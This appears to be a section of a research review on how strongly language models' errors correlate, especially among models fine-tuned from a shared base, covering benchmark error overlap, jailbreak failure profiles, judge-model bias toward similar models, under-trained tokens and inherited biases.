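A base model and its chat version can make quite different errors. On MMLU questions presented in many formats, the correlation between their errors was 0.65 for Llama 3 8B, 0.53 for Mistral 7B and 0.44 for Gemma 7B. Pairs of models from different developers had correlations between 0.33 and 0.50 on the same questions, so the two Gemma models' errors were no more alike than those of some unrelated pairs. Gemma 7B belongs to the same generation as Gemma v1 2B, where a dictionary trained on the base model failed on the chat version. Heavy fine-tuning may explain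 both results, although nobody has measured dictionary transfer and error correlation on the same pair.

The best control for shared data comes from a study of safety failures, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). Models' failure profiles correlated at 0.984 for siblings, 0.811 for separate pretraining runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. Sharing a pretraining run therefore raised the correlation far more than sharing its data did. These siblings also had the same fine-tuning data, so the correlation would probably be lower for siblings that different developers had fine-tuned.

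Research on attention heads suggests one reason why models fine-tuned from the same base might make the same errors. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores heads on how they represent truthfulness to the context, and finds that models inherit the pattern of scores from their base. The scores for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which have different bases, correlated at only 0.10, or 0.31 after the researchers aligned the two models' representations.

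### Wider surveys of correlated errors

Concern about shared errors predates chat models. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) considered what would happen if many employers screened applicants with systems built from the same parts. Their component-sharing hypothesis predicts that such systems will tend to fail the same people. To measure this, they divide the observed rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In the example with 14% joint errors, this ratio is $0.14/0.04 = 3.5$.

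In these experiments, training on the same data reliably made systems' failures overlap more, but building on the same pretrained model did not always do so. For both CLIP, an image model, and RoBERTa, a language model, training a simple classifier on the frozen model's features led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the model did. This fits the idea that systems fail on the same cases when they have to rely on the same features, and that fine-tuning can reduce this overlap. The systems performed different tasks, so the results don't directly show how often two general-purpose chat models built on the same base will fail on the same question.

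In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs that both got a question wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with the 12.7% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

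In a regression on the larger set, sharing a company was associated with about 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. But "architecture" here means the type of code that runs the model. Models that Meta, DeepSeek and the Falcon developers pretrained separately all count as Llama, while some fine-tuned versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 count as Mistral. The 7.6-point figure therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of sharing a base model.

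Yang and Chen reanalysed the same data using actual base models. Successive versions from the same organisation and base had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.48 for models with different bases. This is better evidence, but it covers only 21 same-base pairs and again does not separate the effect of the base from that of the organisation.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models. They may have an undisclosed connection, so public descriptions can't always establish that two models are unrelated.

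*Hidden Clones* (2026) compares 17 models that process images and text. The correlation averaged 0.67 within architecture families and 0.53 across them, and the 17 models were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Some of these families contain quite different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a common base either.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These can't be compared directly with the other figures because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

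### Models that judge their siblings

Correlated errors matter most when one model grades another. A judge model that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark a wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, sometimes more so when both came from the same company.

Goel and colleagues tested whether models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. They measured similarity with CAPA, which extends error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every option. They compared nine judges with 39 models, measuring similarity on multiple-choice questions and having the judges score free-text answers. The correlation between scores and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of this was because better models both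 score higher and resemble capable judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although the 7B Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version, with 41% to the Llama model's 51%. Qwen models of different sizes are pretrained separately, so the judge and the 7B model don't share a base. The bias toward related models evidently doesn't require a common base, and choosing a judge with a different base may not remove it.

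In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. They compared only models from different developers, to keep distillation and continued training from affecting the result, so the trend doesn't cover models fine-tuned from one base. But if unrelated models' errors keep becoming more alike, sharing a base will add less similarity. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that similar post-training may also make models' errors more alike.

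### Faults that begin in pretraining

Under-trained tokens are a simple example of a missing feature. Developers choose a model's vocabulary before pretraining, and it can include tokens that almost never occur in the training text. The input vector for such a token stays close to its random starting value. When the token appears in a prompt, the model may be unable to repeat it or may respond as if the user had written something else. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), named after the under-trained token " SolidGoldMagikarp", describes how to detect such tokens automatically.

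Fine-tuning usually keeps the vocabulary. If a token never occurs in the fine-tuning data either, the examples don't directly train its input vector, so every sibling should inherit the fault. A developer can repair it by adding examples that contain the token, or avoid it by filtering the token out of prompts. Separately pretrained models that use the same vocabulary can also share faulty tokens, so finding the same one in two models doesn't prove they have a common base.

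*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases in pretrained image models tend to remain after fine-tuning, even when the new data doesn't contain them. This makes it hard for developers to rule out a bias by inspecting only their own fine-tuning data.

Some models retain more of their biases after fine-tuning than others. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) compares the gender associations of several image models before and after training on new datasets. Two models with large-scale pretraining kept most of their associations on one of the datasets, and their representations changed less. ResNet18, a shallower network, mostly took on the biases of the new data. If language models behave similarly, models fine-tuned from one base should share the most biases when fine-tuning has changed them the least.

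These studies compare a fine-tuned model with its base, not with other models fine-tuned from that base. They show that a model can inherit a bias from its base, so two models with the same base can share that bias. But one developer may correct a bias that another leaves in place.

### Siblings that err differently

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, confirmed that fine-tuned image models can inherit biases from pretraining, including false associations with a sensitive attribute and poor performance on under-represented groups. They corrected these biases with relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data, often with little effect on accuracy. This is compatible with the finding that biases persist by default, because ordinary fine-tuning data does little to contradict them.

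Itzhak and colleagues used instruction datasets that weren't designed to correct cognitive biases. Their results therefore show which biases tend to remain after general instruction training, but not how hard those biases would be to remove deliberately.

Fine-tuning can also create new errors that other models from the same base don't share. For the five Qwen2.5-1.5B models that Yang and Chen fully fine-tuned, the correlation was 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K. The base model had solved 63% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, while the fine-tuned models solved between 14% and 41%. Training had damaged their mathematical ability, and in a different way in each model.

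The type of test might explain the difference. On MMLU, a model chooses one of four options, while on GSM8K it writes out a solution, and a small difference at any step can change the final answer. Siblings could therefore look almost identical on multiple-choice tests and still fail on different problems in longer work. Unreadable answers don't explain the difference, since every variant in the larger group of ten gave a readable answer to at least 80% of the mathematics problems.

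Equally accurate models fine-tuned from one base aren't necessarily interchangeable either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research on model multiplicity, which found that many models can be equally accurate on a task yet give conflicting predictions about the same person. The size of a shared bias can also differ between models. For example, misleading cues affected Tulu 3 and Meta's chat model to different degrees.
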